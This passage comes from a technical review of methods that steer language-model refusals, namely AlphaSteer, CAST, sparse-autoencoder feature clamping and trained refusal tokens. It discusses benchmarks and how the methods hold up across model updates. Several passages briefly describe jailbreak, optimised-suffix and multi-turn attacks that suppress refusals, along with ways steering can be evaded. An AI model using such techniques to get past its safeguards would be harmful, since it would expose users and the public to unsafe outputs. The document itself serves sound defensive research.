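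### One direction, with a strength that varies

Every column of R is the same vector, and this simplifies the result more than the matrix notation suggests. The solution can always be written as

Δ = r wᵀ, so that Δh = (w · h) r,

where w is a single vector. In the example, w is (0, 0.5). AlphaSteer always steers along r, and only the size and sign of the push depend on the prompt.

This makes AlphaSteer closely similar to CAST. The vector w serves the same purpose as CAST's condition vector, but AlphaSteer multiplies the refusal vector by the score w · h instead of comparing the score with a threshold. Harmless prompts should score about 0 and harmful ones about 1. The same structure means a developer could store two vectors of 4,096 numbers per layer instead of a matrix of 16.8 million numbers.

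Because the score is graded, a harmless prompt that scores 0.3 gets only a mild push, which may not change the answer. The drawback is that AlphaSteer slightly disturbs almost every prompt, including those that CAST would leave alone.

### How well it works

*AlphaSteer* tests the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The paper reports that the models refused many more of these and kept their general abilities. CAST's failure on maths in the same comparison was probably not just the result of one bad fit, because Kwon and colleagues found nearly the same thing in their own setup. Llama 3.1 8B solved 74.6% of a set of school maths problems without CAST and 0.4% with it, though they too were promoting a rival to CAST.

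The better evidence comes from an independent comparison by Canesse and colleagues, who fitted AlphaSteer and CAST on the same harmful prompts and tuned both on the same validation set. Each cell gives AlphaSteer's figure first and CAST's second. The middle columns are percentages, and the last column is the change in MMLU score, in points.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU change |
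|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.5 / 82.5 | 94.2 / 82.4 | −4.9 / −3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2 / 67.5 | 95.8 / 91.4 | −10.3 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 / 81.5 | 73.8 / 70.8 | −2.5 / −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8 / 58.5 | 94.8 / 76.8 | −10.2 / −0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.7 / 44.6 | 74.8 / 94.6 | not given |

On the four smaller models, AlphaSteer refuses more harmful prompts than CAST and answers more of the harmless prompts that resemble them. On Qwen2.5 3B, AlphaSteer nearly meets its goal of leaving harmless prompts alone. The steered model answers 94.2% of these similar but harmless prompts, compared with 98.6% without steering.

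AlphaSteer does worse than CAST on MMLU with every model, and on two of them it loses about ten points. This undercuts its main claimed advantage, which is that it leaves harmless prompts alone. Canesse and colleagues computed the projector from Alpaca and CoCoNot, a set of prompts about when a model should and shouldn't comply. Their MMLU prompts, which put five solved examples before each exam question, resemble neither dataset. The most likely explanation is that the activations from these prompts fall partly outside the sampled range, so the method steers them unintentionally.

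The Llama models show the opposite weakness. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2.5 points on MMLU but refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. Most of these kept the structure of a harmful request without the harmful intent, and the model rarely refused those that reused its alarming words. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion total parameters, answered about three quarters of its harmless neighbours, down from 98.6%. CAST made Scout refuse far fewer harmless neighbours, but also far fewer harmful prompts. AlphaSteer therefore looks best on Llama 3.1 8B if judged only by MMLU, and on Mistral if judged only by harmless neighbours, even though Mistral's MMLU score fell most.

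These figures don't seem to depend on which model wrote the neighbours. When Canesse and colleagues generated them with GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large, AlphaSteer's score on harmless neighbours for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73.8% to 73.2%. The figures may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the validation prompts used for tuning were of the same kinds as the test prompts.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, 2025) tested AlphaSteer on a different task, reducing toxic language. It gave a worse trade-off between toxicity and ability than their own method on all three models, and it did worst on Qwen2.5 7B. They attribute this to overfitting, because the number of entries in the matrix is the square of the activation's width.

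That diagnosis seems only partly right. As shown above, the regression fits one vector w per layer, not a full matrix of independent numbers. The projector is a more plausible cause. Their own method used 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones. If AlphaSteer had the same data, the neutral activations could span at most 32 of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5 7B, and almost any new neutral sentence would have a sizeable component in the supposed null space. *AlphaSteer* reports that usefulness falls when the projector is computed from fewer harmless samples, which is consistent with this explanation.

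*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies AlphaSteer's construction to models that take images as well as text, and also claims to leave harmless inputs alone.

### What AlphaSteer stores, and what an update could break

| Stored part | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Refusal vector r, one per steered layer | how the model represents refusing, and which harmful prompts it refused |
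| Projector P | where harmless activations lie |
| Learned matrix Δ̃ | the projector, the refusal vector and where harmful activations lie |
| Layers | where harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to separate, and where steering takes effect |
| Strength α | how strongly later layers respond |

The model uses only the product Δ̃P at inference, so a developer can discard the projector P after fitting. But the product still incorporates P, so it reflects where harmless activations lay at the time of fitting.

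The guarantee for harmless prompts covers only activations in the range that the sampled prompts spanned, and even there some steering can leak through because the null space is approximate. A new kind of harmless prompt can fall outside this range even if the model has not changed. An update to the model can also move prompts out of the range, as in the third row of the worked example, and the leak may then affect every kind of harmless prompt at once. Raising α to restore weakened refusals would multiply the leak by the same factor.

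Steering at several layers could make this worse. If steering shifts a harmless prompt's activation at one layer, the activation at the next steered layer will also be altered, and the projector there was not fitted to handle it.

The activations of harmful prompts can drift too. If the harmful activation in the example moved from (1, 2) to (2, 1), the stored matrix would give it only half the refusal vector. A change in the refusal direction would also weaken refusals. As with CAST, the scores show which failure has occurred. Harmful prompts score well below 1 if their activations have drifted, but if the refusal direction has changed, they still score about 1 and the model answers anyway.

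No published study seems to have applied a stored AlphaSteer matrix to a fine-tuned model and measured the effect. *AlphaSteer* lists larger models and reasoning models as untested. The Llama 4 Scout result partly fills the gap on larger models, but Canesse and colleagues fitted the method separately to each model, so their work covers only recomputed interventions.

Recomputing takes little work in principle. It requires new activations on the same prompts, one calculation per layer, and a search for the layers and strength. The developer also has to sort the harmful prompts again, because the updated model may refuse different ones. After training that strengthens refusal, the model may refuse nearly all of them, leaving too few answered prompts to compute r. The developer would then first have to find harmful prompts that the model still answers.

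## Steering Phi-3 Mini through one sparse autoencoder feature

CAST and AlphaSteer obtain a refusal vector by comparing groups of examples. Another source of candidate vectors is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns thousands of directions, called features, from a model's activations without labels. A developer can then search these features for one that controls refusal. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. Raising one feature made the model refuse almost every unsafe prompt in a test set, but also cut its scores on general knowledge and school maths by about half.

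### How clamping works

An SAE first encodes an activation h as a list of feature values a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Each value measures how strongly one feature is present, and almost all of them are zero. The SAE then decodes the list into an approximation of the original activation,

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and b is a fixed vector. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. In a Top-k SAE, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, the encoder keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With so few features available for each token, a feature tends to specialise in something recognisable, such as Python code. The approximation always misses part of the activation, and this missing part is the error term e = h − ĥ.

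To clamp feature i, one replaces its value with a constant c before decoding. Only one term of the sum changes, from aᵢdᵢ to cdᵢ, so the decoder's output becomes ĥ + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ. O'Brien and colleagues add the error term back, which gives

h′ = ĥ + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ + e = h + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ.

Clamping is therefore equivalent to adding the steering vector dᵢ with strength c − aᵢ. The formula no longer includes the other features.

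Each direction in this SAE has length 1, so the push is c − aᵢ units along dᵢ. With a clamp of 12, a token where the feature is absent (aᵢ = 0) gets a push of 12, and a token where the feature already has a value of 5 gets a push of 7. The feature ends up at 12 on both tokens. A token with a natural value of 15 would get a push of −3, so a clamp meant to strengthen refusal would slightly weaken it there.

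AlphaSteer steers harmful prompts strongly and is designed to leave harmless ones unchanged. Clamping tends to steer harmless prompts more, because a refusal feature is most likely to be inactive on them, and when it is, clamping adds nearly the full 12 units.

### Finding feature 22373

O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs at every sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and used the one after layer 6, which had by far the lowest training loss. It has 24,576 features, eight times the number of dimensions in an activation (3,072), and keeps 32 of them active for each token. Training used about two billion tokens of text and took about a week on one GPU. Web pages made up 86% of the examples, and most of the others were conversations with chatbots.

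The search for a refusal feature began with a single prompt, which asked for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Phi-3 Mini refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers clamped each of these to 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a test set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them dressed up as role play or hypothetical scenarios. Some of the results, in percent:

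| Feature clamped to 12 | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5 | 5.8 |
| 22373 | 97 | 65 |
| 20528 | 84 | 18 |
| 10220 | 71 | 14 |
| 216 | 34 | 30 |

Only nine of the 52 features raised refusal of unsafe prompts by more than one percentage point, and many lowered it. A feature that is active during a refusal therefore usually does little to cause it, and a developer has to steer with each candidate to find the ones that do. O'Brien and colleagues present the lack of labelled contrasting prompts as an advantage of SAE steering, but this applies only to training the SAE. Choosing among the 52 features took 250 labelled prompts.

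### Results at clamps of 10 and 12

O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373, which had the strongest effect on unsafe prompts, and tested it clamped at 10 and 12. They compared clamping with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to be responsible and to refuse users who keep rephrasing the same request. The results are percentages.

| Test | No steering | System prompt | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
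|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, unsafe prompts refused | 58.33 | 69.50 | 90.65 | 96.02 |
| WildGuard, safe prompts refused | 6.03 | 18.10 | 40.63 | 68.36 |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 21.60 | 55.20 | 36.40 | 45.60 |
| MMLU | 68.80 | 68.00 | 58.62 | 35.98 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.50 | 83.50 | 69.98 | 35.56 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.00 | 67.20 | 60.11 | 53.82 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.92 | 29.36 | 42.74 | 32.58 |

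The feature hardly distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones. Clamping it at 10 raised refusals on WildGuard by 32 points for unsafe prompts and 35 points for safe ones. Clamping it at 12 raised them by 38 and 62 points.

Feature 20528 looks like the better choice for most purposes. Clamping it to 12 raised the refusal rate to 79.10% on unsafe WildGuard prompts and 19.47% on safe ones. The GSM8K score fell only to 76.88%, but MMLU dropped to 57.51%. Clamping both features to 12 raised the refusal rate on safe prompts to 90.26% and lowered MMLU to 25.97%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

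In the multi-turn attacks, another language model holds a conversation of up to ten turns with the target, starting with innocent questions and working towards a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues ran about 100 conversations on each of five topics. On average, the system prompt did better than either clamp. It cut the success rate to under 8% for malware and vaccine misinformation, but the Molotov cocktail attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time, more often than with no defence. With a clamp of 12, they succeeded 45.45% of the time.

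This comparison is weak evidence either way. An appendix reports another run with what appears to be the same system prompt. Its refusal rates on WildGuard and on XSTest's unsafe prompts are identical, but its average attack success rate is 71.2%. O'Brien and colleagues say the differences between their baselines show how hard it is to use a language model as the judge. If the judge can change a result by 40 points, the 3-point gap between the system prompt and a clamp of 12 means little.

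Weaker clamps look much better. One type of attack appends an optimised string to a harmful prompt, which suppresses refusal and makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. When the researchers clamped both features to 4, the success rate of these attacks fell from 53.75% to 13.00%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose slightly. A weak clamp may be enough here because it restores exactly what the attack suppresses. However, the researchers optimised the strings against the unsteered model, and strings optimised against the steered model might succeed more often.

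They repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping their best feature to 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.81% to 72.81% and of safe ones from 3.07% to 6.88%, and lowered MMLU by 2.4 points, which is a reasonable trade. At a clamp of 3, though, GSM8K fell from 78.85% to 7.05%. Phi-3 Mini tolerated a clamp of 10 with far less damage, so the clamp value has to be chosen separately for each model.

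### Why exam scores fall when the model refuses nothing

The steered model tried to answer the MMLU questions but got more of them wrong. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals, which could have explained the lower scores, and found none. The model chose option C far more often than any other, and its scores fell in every broad category. Its world history score dropped from 81% to 27%.

The SAE's imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain the drop in benchmark scores either. When the researchers passed Phi-3 Mini's activations through the SAE without clamping any features, MMLU fell to 66.46% and GSM8K rose to 85.67%.

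Clamping a feature unrelated to refusal also damages the model. Feature 216 makes the model talk about Western philosophy, and clamping it could hurt the scores even more than clamping the refusal feature. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating them. It answered a question about cancelling a phone subscription with remarks on Kant. These results suggest that clamping in general causes the damage.

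O'Brien and colleagues do not establish why clamping does harm, but the clamping formula suggests two possible causes. An exam question barely activates the refusal feature, so the clamp adds close to 12 units to the model's activations and may take them outside the range later layers can handle. Arditi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the damage their own steering did on harmless prompts. Alternatively, the harm may come from overlap among the autoencoder's 24,576 feature directions, which share only 3,072 dimensions.

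Both effects probably contribute, but the figures fit the first one better. Overlap alone should do damage roughly in proportion to the length of the push. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 makes the push only a fifth longer but more than triples the loss on MMLU, from 10 points to 33. We would expect a sudden drop like this if activations were leaving a familiar range.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the feature's natural value instead of fixing it, so that prompts without the feature would not be steered, but this failed to spare harmless prompts. Multiplying by 100 left refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts unchanged and raised refusals of safe ones from 21.6% to 32.8%. Multiplying by 500 reduced the MMLU score to 1.8%, far below guessing, presumably because the model had stopped giving valid answers. The feature is evidently slightly active on exam questions, and a large enough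 factor makes that activation strong.

Steering only some prompts worked better. As in CAST, the researchers tested each prompt first, but they used a separate classifier from the makers of WildGuard to decide which prompts were unsafe. With the feature clamped to 12 on those prompts alone, the model refused 85.90% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.10% of safe ones, and it scored 66.19% on MMLU and 84.69% on GSM8K. Assuming steering lowered accuracy on flagged questions by the usual amount, the classifier flagged about 8% of MMLU. The WildGuard figures make the method look better than it is, because the classifier was used on its makers' own test set and also judged which replies were refusals. If a jailbreak fools the classifier, the model is not steered.

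A developer could also try to choose features with fewer side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether statistics that take little compute can identify such features before steering. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction at a fixed strength, which avoids the sign flips that clamping can cause. Duan then measured how consistent the effect on the model's next-token predictions was across texts, and how many features at a later layer changed relative to the size of that effect. The predictors included how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours and how strongly the feature directly affects the output.

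The predictions were useful to varying degrees. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that Duan's method ranked as clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features than messy ones did, but their effects were no more consistent. In GPT-2 small, the clean features disturbed fewer later features and had more consistent effects. The best predictor differed between models, and switching to a wider SAE for Llama changed which of these two benefits appeared. Duan used encyclopedia text and didn't choose features for their role in refusal, so we don't know whether the method would have favoured feature 20528 over 22373.

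### Moving an SAE to another version of the model

Replacing an SAE takes far more compute than recomputing a difference in means. A new SAE also numbers its features differently, and even two SAEs trained on the same activations share only some of their features. After retraining the SAE, a developer can't just look up feature 22373 and has to search for a refusal feature again.

It would therefore help if an old SAE worked on a new version of the model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models and then swapped them. On Mistral 7B the swap worked well. The chat model's loss was 1.70 with its own activations, 1.78 when the chat SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations at one layer, and 1.80 when the base SAE's reconstruction did. The base SAE explained less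 of the variation in the chat activations (60.9%, against 69.2% for the chat SAE), but using it raised the loss by only 0.02 more. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

There were two exceptions. The swapped SAEs could not reconstruct unusually large activations, which occur on less than 1% of tokens, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. The researchers left these out of the main comparison. The swap also failed completely on the first version of Gemma 2B, where post-training had changed the weights more than usual.

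The same split appears after later fine-tuning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* applied SAEs trained on two base models to versions that other developers had trained further, one for maths and one for Python code.

| | Mistral 7B, maths | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations, base and fine-tuned | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Variance explained on the base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
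| Variance explained on the fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Average correlation of a feature's values in the two models | 0.958 | 0.39 |

A value of −10.27 means that the SAE's errors were more than eleven times as large as the variation it was meant to explain. Even so, about 10% of the sampled Gemma features had values that correlated above 0.8 between the two models, so some features kept responding to the same text even though the SAE as a whole failed. The Gemma model had been through chat training before the Python training, and Kissane and colleagues had already found that chat training alone could make a Gemma SAE fail, so the Python data may not be the cause.

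The problem also occurs in models that process images. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the old SAE reconstructed the model's activations less accurately than a guess of all zeros.

Repairing an SAE can take much less compute than training a new one. Kissane and colleagues trained their Mistral base SAE further on 5 million tokens of chat activations, and it then reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. They didn't check whether its features still made sense. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred SAE weights between models of different sizes, using a matrix that maps one model's activations onto the other's. The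 transferred weights served as a starting point for training that required less compute.

### The training text matters more than the model version

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a usable refusal feature. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the same group trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat with identical settings. One learned from the Pile, which is largely web text, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The group then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from each SAE's features.

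One feature of the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction more closely than 32 features of the web-text SAE combined. It was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the web-text SAE seemed to represent mentions of harm and was active on words such as "bomb". The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a feature for them.

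An SAE trained on the base version of Qwen using chat text captured the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model using web text. This suggests that an SAE trained on suitable text before post-training may be more useful to a developer than a newer one trained on web pages. The evidence comes from one very small model and one SAE per condition, so chance variation between training runs could have affected the result.

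The SAE for Phi-3 Mini was trained mostly on web pages, with some conversations and jailbreaks mixed in. A larger share of chat text might have produced a cleaner feature than 22373, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test other mixtures.

### Feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an SAE's features still represent the same things in a new model when the SAE still reconstructs that model's activations. It trains SAEs on the base models and applies them to the chat models in six base-chat pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Moving from web text to chat text raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5 percentage points, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 or 3. The change of text therefore hurt reconstruction more than the change of model did, which agrees with the Qwen result.

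Galichin and colleagues then fed the same web text to both models in each pair and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these tokens, the SAE still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well, but with different features. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift. In their view, post-training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

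The overlap figures exaggerate the typical change because the researchers chose the tokens that had changed most. Their test on refusal is more informative. In Gemma 2 2B, they ranked the SAE's features by how much more active each was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. Only five of the top 64 features appeared on both lists.

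They next used each list to build the closest match to the chat model's refusal direction. The vector from the chat list had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, and the vector from the base list had 0.34. Adding the chat-list vector to the chat model's activations made it refuse about half of 100 harmless prompts, while adding the base-list vector made it refuse fewer than 5%. Both lists came from the same SAE, so the SAE still worked after post-training, but features chosen beforehand would have been nearly useless for inducing refusal.

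This is an extreme case. A base model doesn't refuse, so its activations can't be used to identify which features will later drive refusal. An update from one chat model to the next may well change less. The result is also in slight tension with Arditi and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts already line up with the refusal direction in base models. The two results are compatible if the base model represents harm along part of that direction and post-training adds the part that later layers need to produce a refusal.

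*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) comes closer to what a developer does when updating a product. Chopra fine-tuned copies of a chat model, Gemma 3 1B, on four tasks, one of which was refusing harmful requests. After 2,000 training examples of refusals, the cosine similarities with the original model were as follows.

| Layer | Raw activations | SAE feature values |
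|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Training on logical inference changed the features more, down to 0.557 at layer 22, while the raw activations stayed at 0.960.

The two measures can disagree this much if a large part of each activation is the same for every token. Suppose an activation is (10, 2, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 2) afterwards, and the first number is about 10 for every token. The cosine similarity is 100/104, or 0.96, but the part that differs between tokens has turned by a right angle, from (2, 0) to (0, 2). An SAE can subtract the constant part, so its features can change a lot. Thresholds may also contribute, since a tiny change in the activation can switch an SAE feature on or off if it is near its threshold. A cosine similarity of 0.98 between raw activations is therefore weak evidence that a stored feature still behaves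 as it did before fine-tuning.

An average over all features doesn't show how much any particular one changed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned on maths, most of the change fell on a small subset of features. A refusal feature might or might not be in that subset. *From Weights to Features* (2026) describes a training method that uses a frozen SAE to track how far each feature's values have moved from those in the original model, and limits the movement. In principle, a developer could use this method to protect at least the values of a refusal feature.

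### Three ways a stored feature can fail

Poor reconstruction is the easiest failure to notice, because a developer only has to measure how much variance the old SAE explains on the new model. It matters less for steering when the error term is kept, because that term adds back whatever the SAE missed. The steered activation is then h + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ however bad the reconstruction is. The encoder can still misestimate aᵢ. If it outputs 3 where it should output 0, a clamp of 12 adds 9 units instead of 12. Without the error term, the model would have to run on the reconstruction itself, which would wreck a model like the Python version of Gemma 2B. Training the SAE further on a few million tokens may be enough to repair it.

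A feature's meaning can change even when the SAE's reconstruction stays good, as in the drift that Galichin and colleagues measured. Suppose fine-tuning leaves feature 22373 active on medical questions instead of refusals. Under a constant clamp, this shift changes only the size of the push, not its direction dᵢ. The shift does more damage if the developer also uses the feature to decide when to steer, because steering would then switch on for the wrong prompts. The developer can detect the shift by running the same prompts through the model from before and after fine-tuning and comparing the feature's values. They can fix it by repeating the feature search with the old SAE, using one refused prompt and a few hundred test prompts.

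The feature may also stop affecting refusal. The later layers turn a shift along dᵢ into a refusal, and retraining can change those layers while the SAE's variance explained and the feature's values at layer 6 still look normal. To detect this, the developer has to clamp the feature in the new model and count refusals.

The choice of feature probably affects the risk. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied base-model SAEs to two chat models and found separate features for harm and for refusal. Some of these features were shared across types of harm, and the harm features acted on the refusal features. A clamp on a harm feature works only as long as that link holds, so a clamp on a refusal feature, which doesn't depend on it, should be more likely to survive an update that changes which topics the model objects to.

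Like Galichin and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues used an old SAE but chose the features on the chat model. None of these studies took a refusal feature and a clamp value chosen on one chat model and applied both to a later version. Anyone with a fine-tuned copy of Phi-3 Mini could run this experiment with little compute by clamping feature 22373 to 10 and rerunning the 250 WildGuard prompts.

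## Refusal tokens: setting the refusal rate with a trained token

CAST, AlphaSteer and clamping all change the activations of an already trained model, so the developer must first find a vector or feature that controls refusal. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) instead train the model to write a special token before every reply, one kind for refusals and another for answers. The developer then sets the refusal rate by choosing how probable the refuse token must be before the model writes it.

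In this section, a refusal token is an extra vocabulary entry that never occurs in normal text. *What Drives Representation Steering?* uses "refusal tokens" to mean ordinary words that tend to open a refusal, such as "I".

### From a probability to a decision

The training data are ordinary pairs of prompts and replies, with a refuse token before each refusal and a respond token before each answer. The model learns to predict the reply one token at a time, starting with the special token, which it has to predict from the prompt alone. Since the rest of the reply comes after that token, the model also learns to follow a refuse token with a refusal.

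For each new prompt, the model assigns the refuse token a probability p. The software compares p with a threshold T and writes the refuse token if p > T and the respond token otherwise. The model then continues from that token. Changing T does not change the model's weights.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for three prompts.

| Prompt | Right reply | p | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
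| How do I forge a prescription? | refuse | 0.70 | refuses | refuses |
| What did my neighbour eat today? | refuse, since the model can't know | 0.30 | answers | refuses |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | answer | 0.15 | answers | refuses |

At T = 0.5 the model makes one correct refusal and no false ones, but misses the question about the neighbour. At T = 0.1 it makes two correct refusals and one false one. F1, the score that CAST's grid search maximises, is 0.67 at the higher threshold and 0.80 at the lower one. At T = 0.2 the model would get all three prompts right. With thousands of real prompts, the scores of those it should refuse and those it should answer overlap, so the model makes some mistakes at every threshold.

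If p can be taken at face value, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Refusing is the better bet when p times the cost of a missed refusal exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false one, which gives

T = cost of a false refusal / (cost of a false refusal + cost of a missed refusal).

A developer who considers a missed refusal four times as bad as an unnecessary one should set T to 1/5. This only works if the model is calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the prompts with p = 0.3 should be refused. Otherwise the developer has to find T by trying values on labelled prompts.

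Some systems use a logit bias in place of a threshold. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and adding b to it multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ. If the refuse and respond tokens share all the probability, picking the likelier one after adding b is the same as using

T = 1/(1 + eᵇ).

A bias of 1.39 therefore gives a threshold of 0.2.

The forum post *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models* proposes a similar marker and gives a good reason for thresholding it. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a model with a 99% chance of refusing a request will still comply about once in a hundred tries. With a threshold, the model's initial choice to refuse or comply is the same every time. The post also advises developers to strip the marker from the reply and stop users from typing it into a prompt.

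### One token per category

A single token treats a request for a weapon and a question about tomorrow's lottery numbers alike. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained models with a separate refuse token for each of five categories. The categories come from CoCoNot, the dataset that Canesse and colleagues used for AlphaSteer's projector:

- requests that raise safety concerns
- incomplete requests, for instance ones built on a false premise
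- unsupported requests, which need something the model doesn't have
- indeterminate requests, which have no settled answer
- humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person with a body and a private life.

A developer can turn off one category of refusals by preventing the model from generating that category's token. For example, a company that sells a role-play character could turn off refusals of humanizing requests but keep safety refusals.

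A model with several refuse tokens can apply the threshold T in more than one way. One scheme compares only the probability of the most probable refuse token with T. The other adds up the probabilities of all the refuse tokens, compares the sum with T, and writes the most probable refuse token if the sum is high enough.

If a user asks which of two new phones people will remember in 2040, the model might assign a probability of 0.25 to the indeterminate token, 0.20 to unsupported, 0.10 to incomplete and 0.45 to respond. With T = 0.5, the first scheme answers, because no refuse token gets above 0.25. The second refuses, because the refuse tokens sum to 0.55. The sum is better at catching prompts that the model should refuse when it is unclear which category applies. Comparing single tokens makes it easy to give each category its own threshold. The forum post suggests a threshold of 50% for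 requests that are merely impolite and 1% for those that could do serious harm.

Suppression works only as well as the categories are separated. If another prompt gets probabilities of 0.6 for indeterminate, 0.3 for unsupported and 0.1 for respond, then switching off the indeterminate token leaves unsupported as the most probable, and the model still refuses, but under a different category. CAST had the same problem with legal questions.

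Other researchers have used category tokens for harm that appears partway through a reply. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a special token when a reply has turned harmful, repeat the offending passage and then replace it. Each safety policy can have its own token, so a medical researcher could use a logit bias on one token to weaken the policy against giving medical information. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model writes a category token and then a second token that specifies how far back the software should go, instead of repeating the harmful passage.

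### The experiment on Llama 3 8B

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 10,000 examples of refusals and about 1,000 near misses, which are prompts that resemble the refused ones but should be answered. Near misses matter because if every training prompt about poison ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse whenever the word appears.

The test set has 1,000 prompts to refuse and 379 to answer, so F1 favors models that refuse a lot. A model that refused every prompt would have 72.5% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.84. This makes a score of 0.90 less impressive than it sounds, and anyone choosing a threshold by F1 should also check how many of the 379 answerable prompts the model refuses. In a real service, where nearly all prompts should be answered, the threshold with the best F1 on this test would probably be too low.

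A separate test used questions about dates. The test is a useful addition because a model may have to refuse a harmless question if it doesn't know the answer. The refusal directions in the previous sections mostly come from harmful prompts, but a token can cover any kind of refusal for which the developer has examples.

A language model judged which replies were refusals, and checks of its labels found about 91% and 95% agreement. At those rates, one would expect between 69 and 124 wrong labels in a test set of this size, so small differences in F1 between two training recipes are weak evidence that one is better.

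### How firmly the token controls the reply

A developer who uses refusal tokens doesn't have to collect contrasting prompts, choose a layer or search for a strength. Lowering T also does less violence to the model's internal state than adding a vector, because the model has read thousands of replies that begin with a refuse token. The price is that the developer must train the model first. CAST works on a model that somebody else finished, and refusal tokens don't. (A model trained with these tokens can still be steered by vectors, and researchers have extracted them from one.)

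In *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze the model's weights and trained only one artificial token, typically made up of 4,096 numbers, to go in front of the text. The token is meant to separate harmful from harmless prompts better, and they report a good balance between safety and helpfulness across nine models.

Jain and colleagues' method works only if the model has learned that a refuse token leads to a refusal. They say that nothing guarantees this, and they report 29 and 46 cases in which the token and the reply didn't match. These numbers are small compared with 1,379 test prompts, and some of the mismatches may be errors by the judge. Mismatches should become more common at extreme thresholds. If T is 0.01, the software will use a refuse token for many plainly harmless questions, a combination that hardly ever occurs in the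 training data.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gives a reason to expect the link to be strong in most models. It found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and that even a model without safety training gives fewer harmful replies if somebody writes the opening of a refusal for it. A refuse token comes at the start of the reply, so it has to do little more than select an opening.

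Pushing a model towards refusal seems easier than pushing it away. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared a chat model with its base model on harmful prompts and listed the 50 ordinary tokens whose probability post-training had raised most, among them "I", "cannot" and "assistant". In Qwen2.5 7B, adding 5 to the logit of each of these tokens cut the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 33.5% to 0.5%. Banning all 50 raised it only to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had almost no effect.

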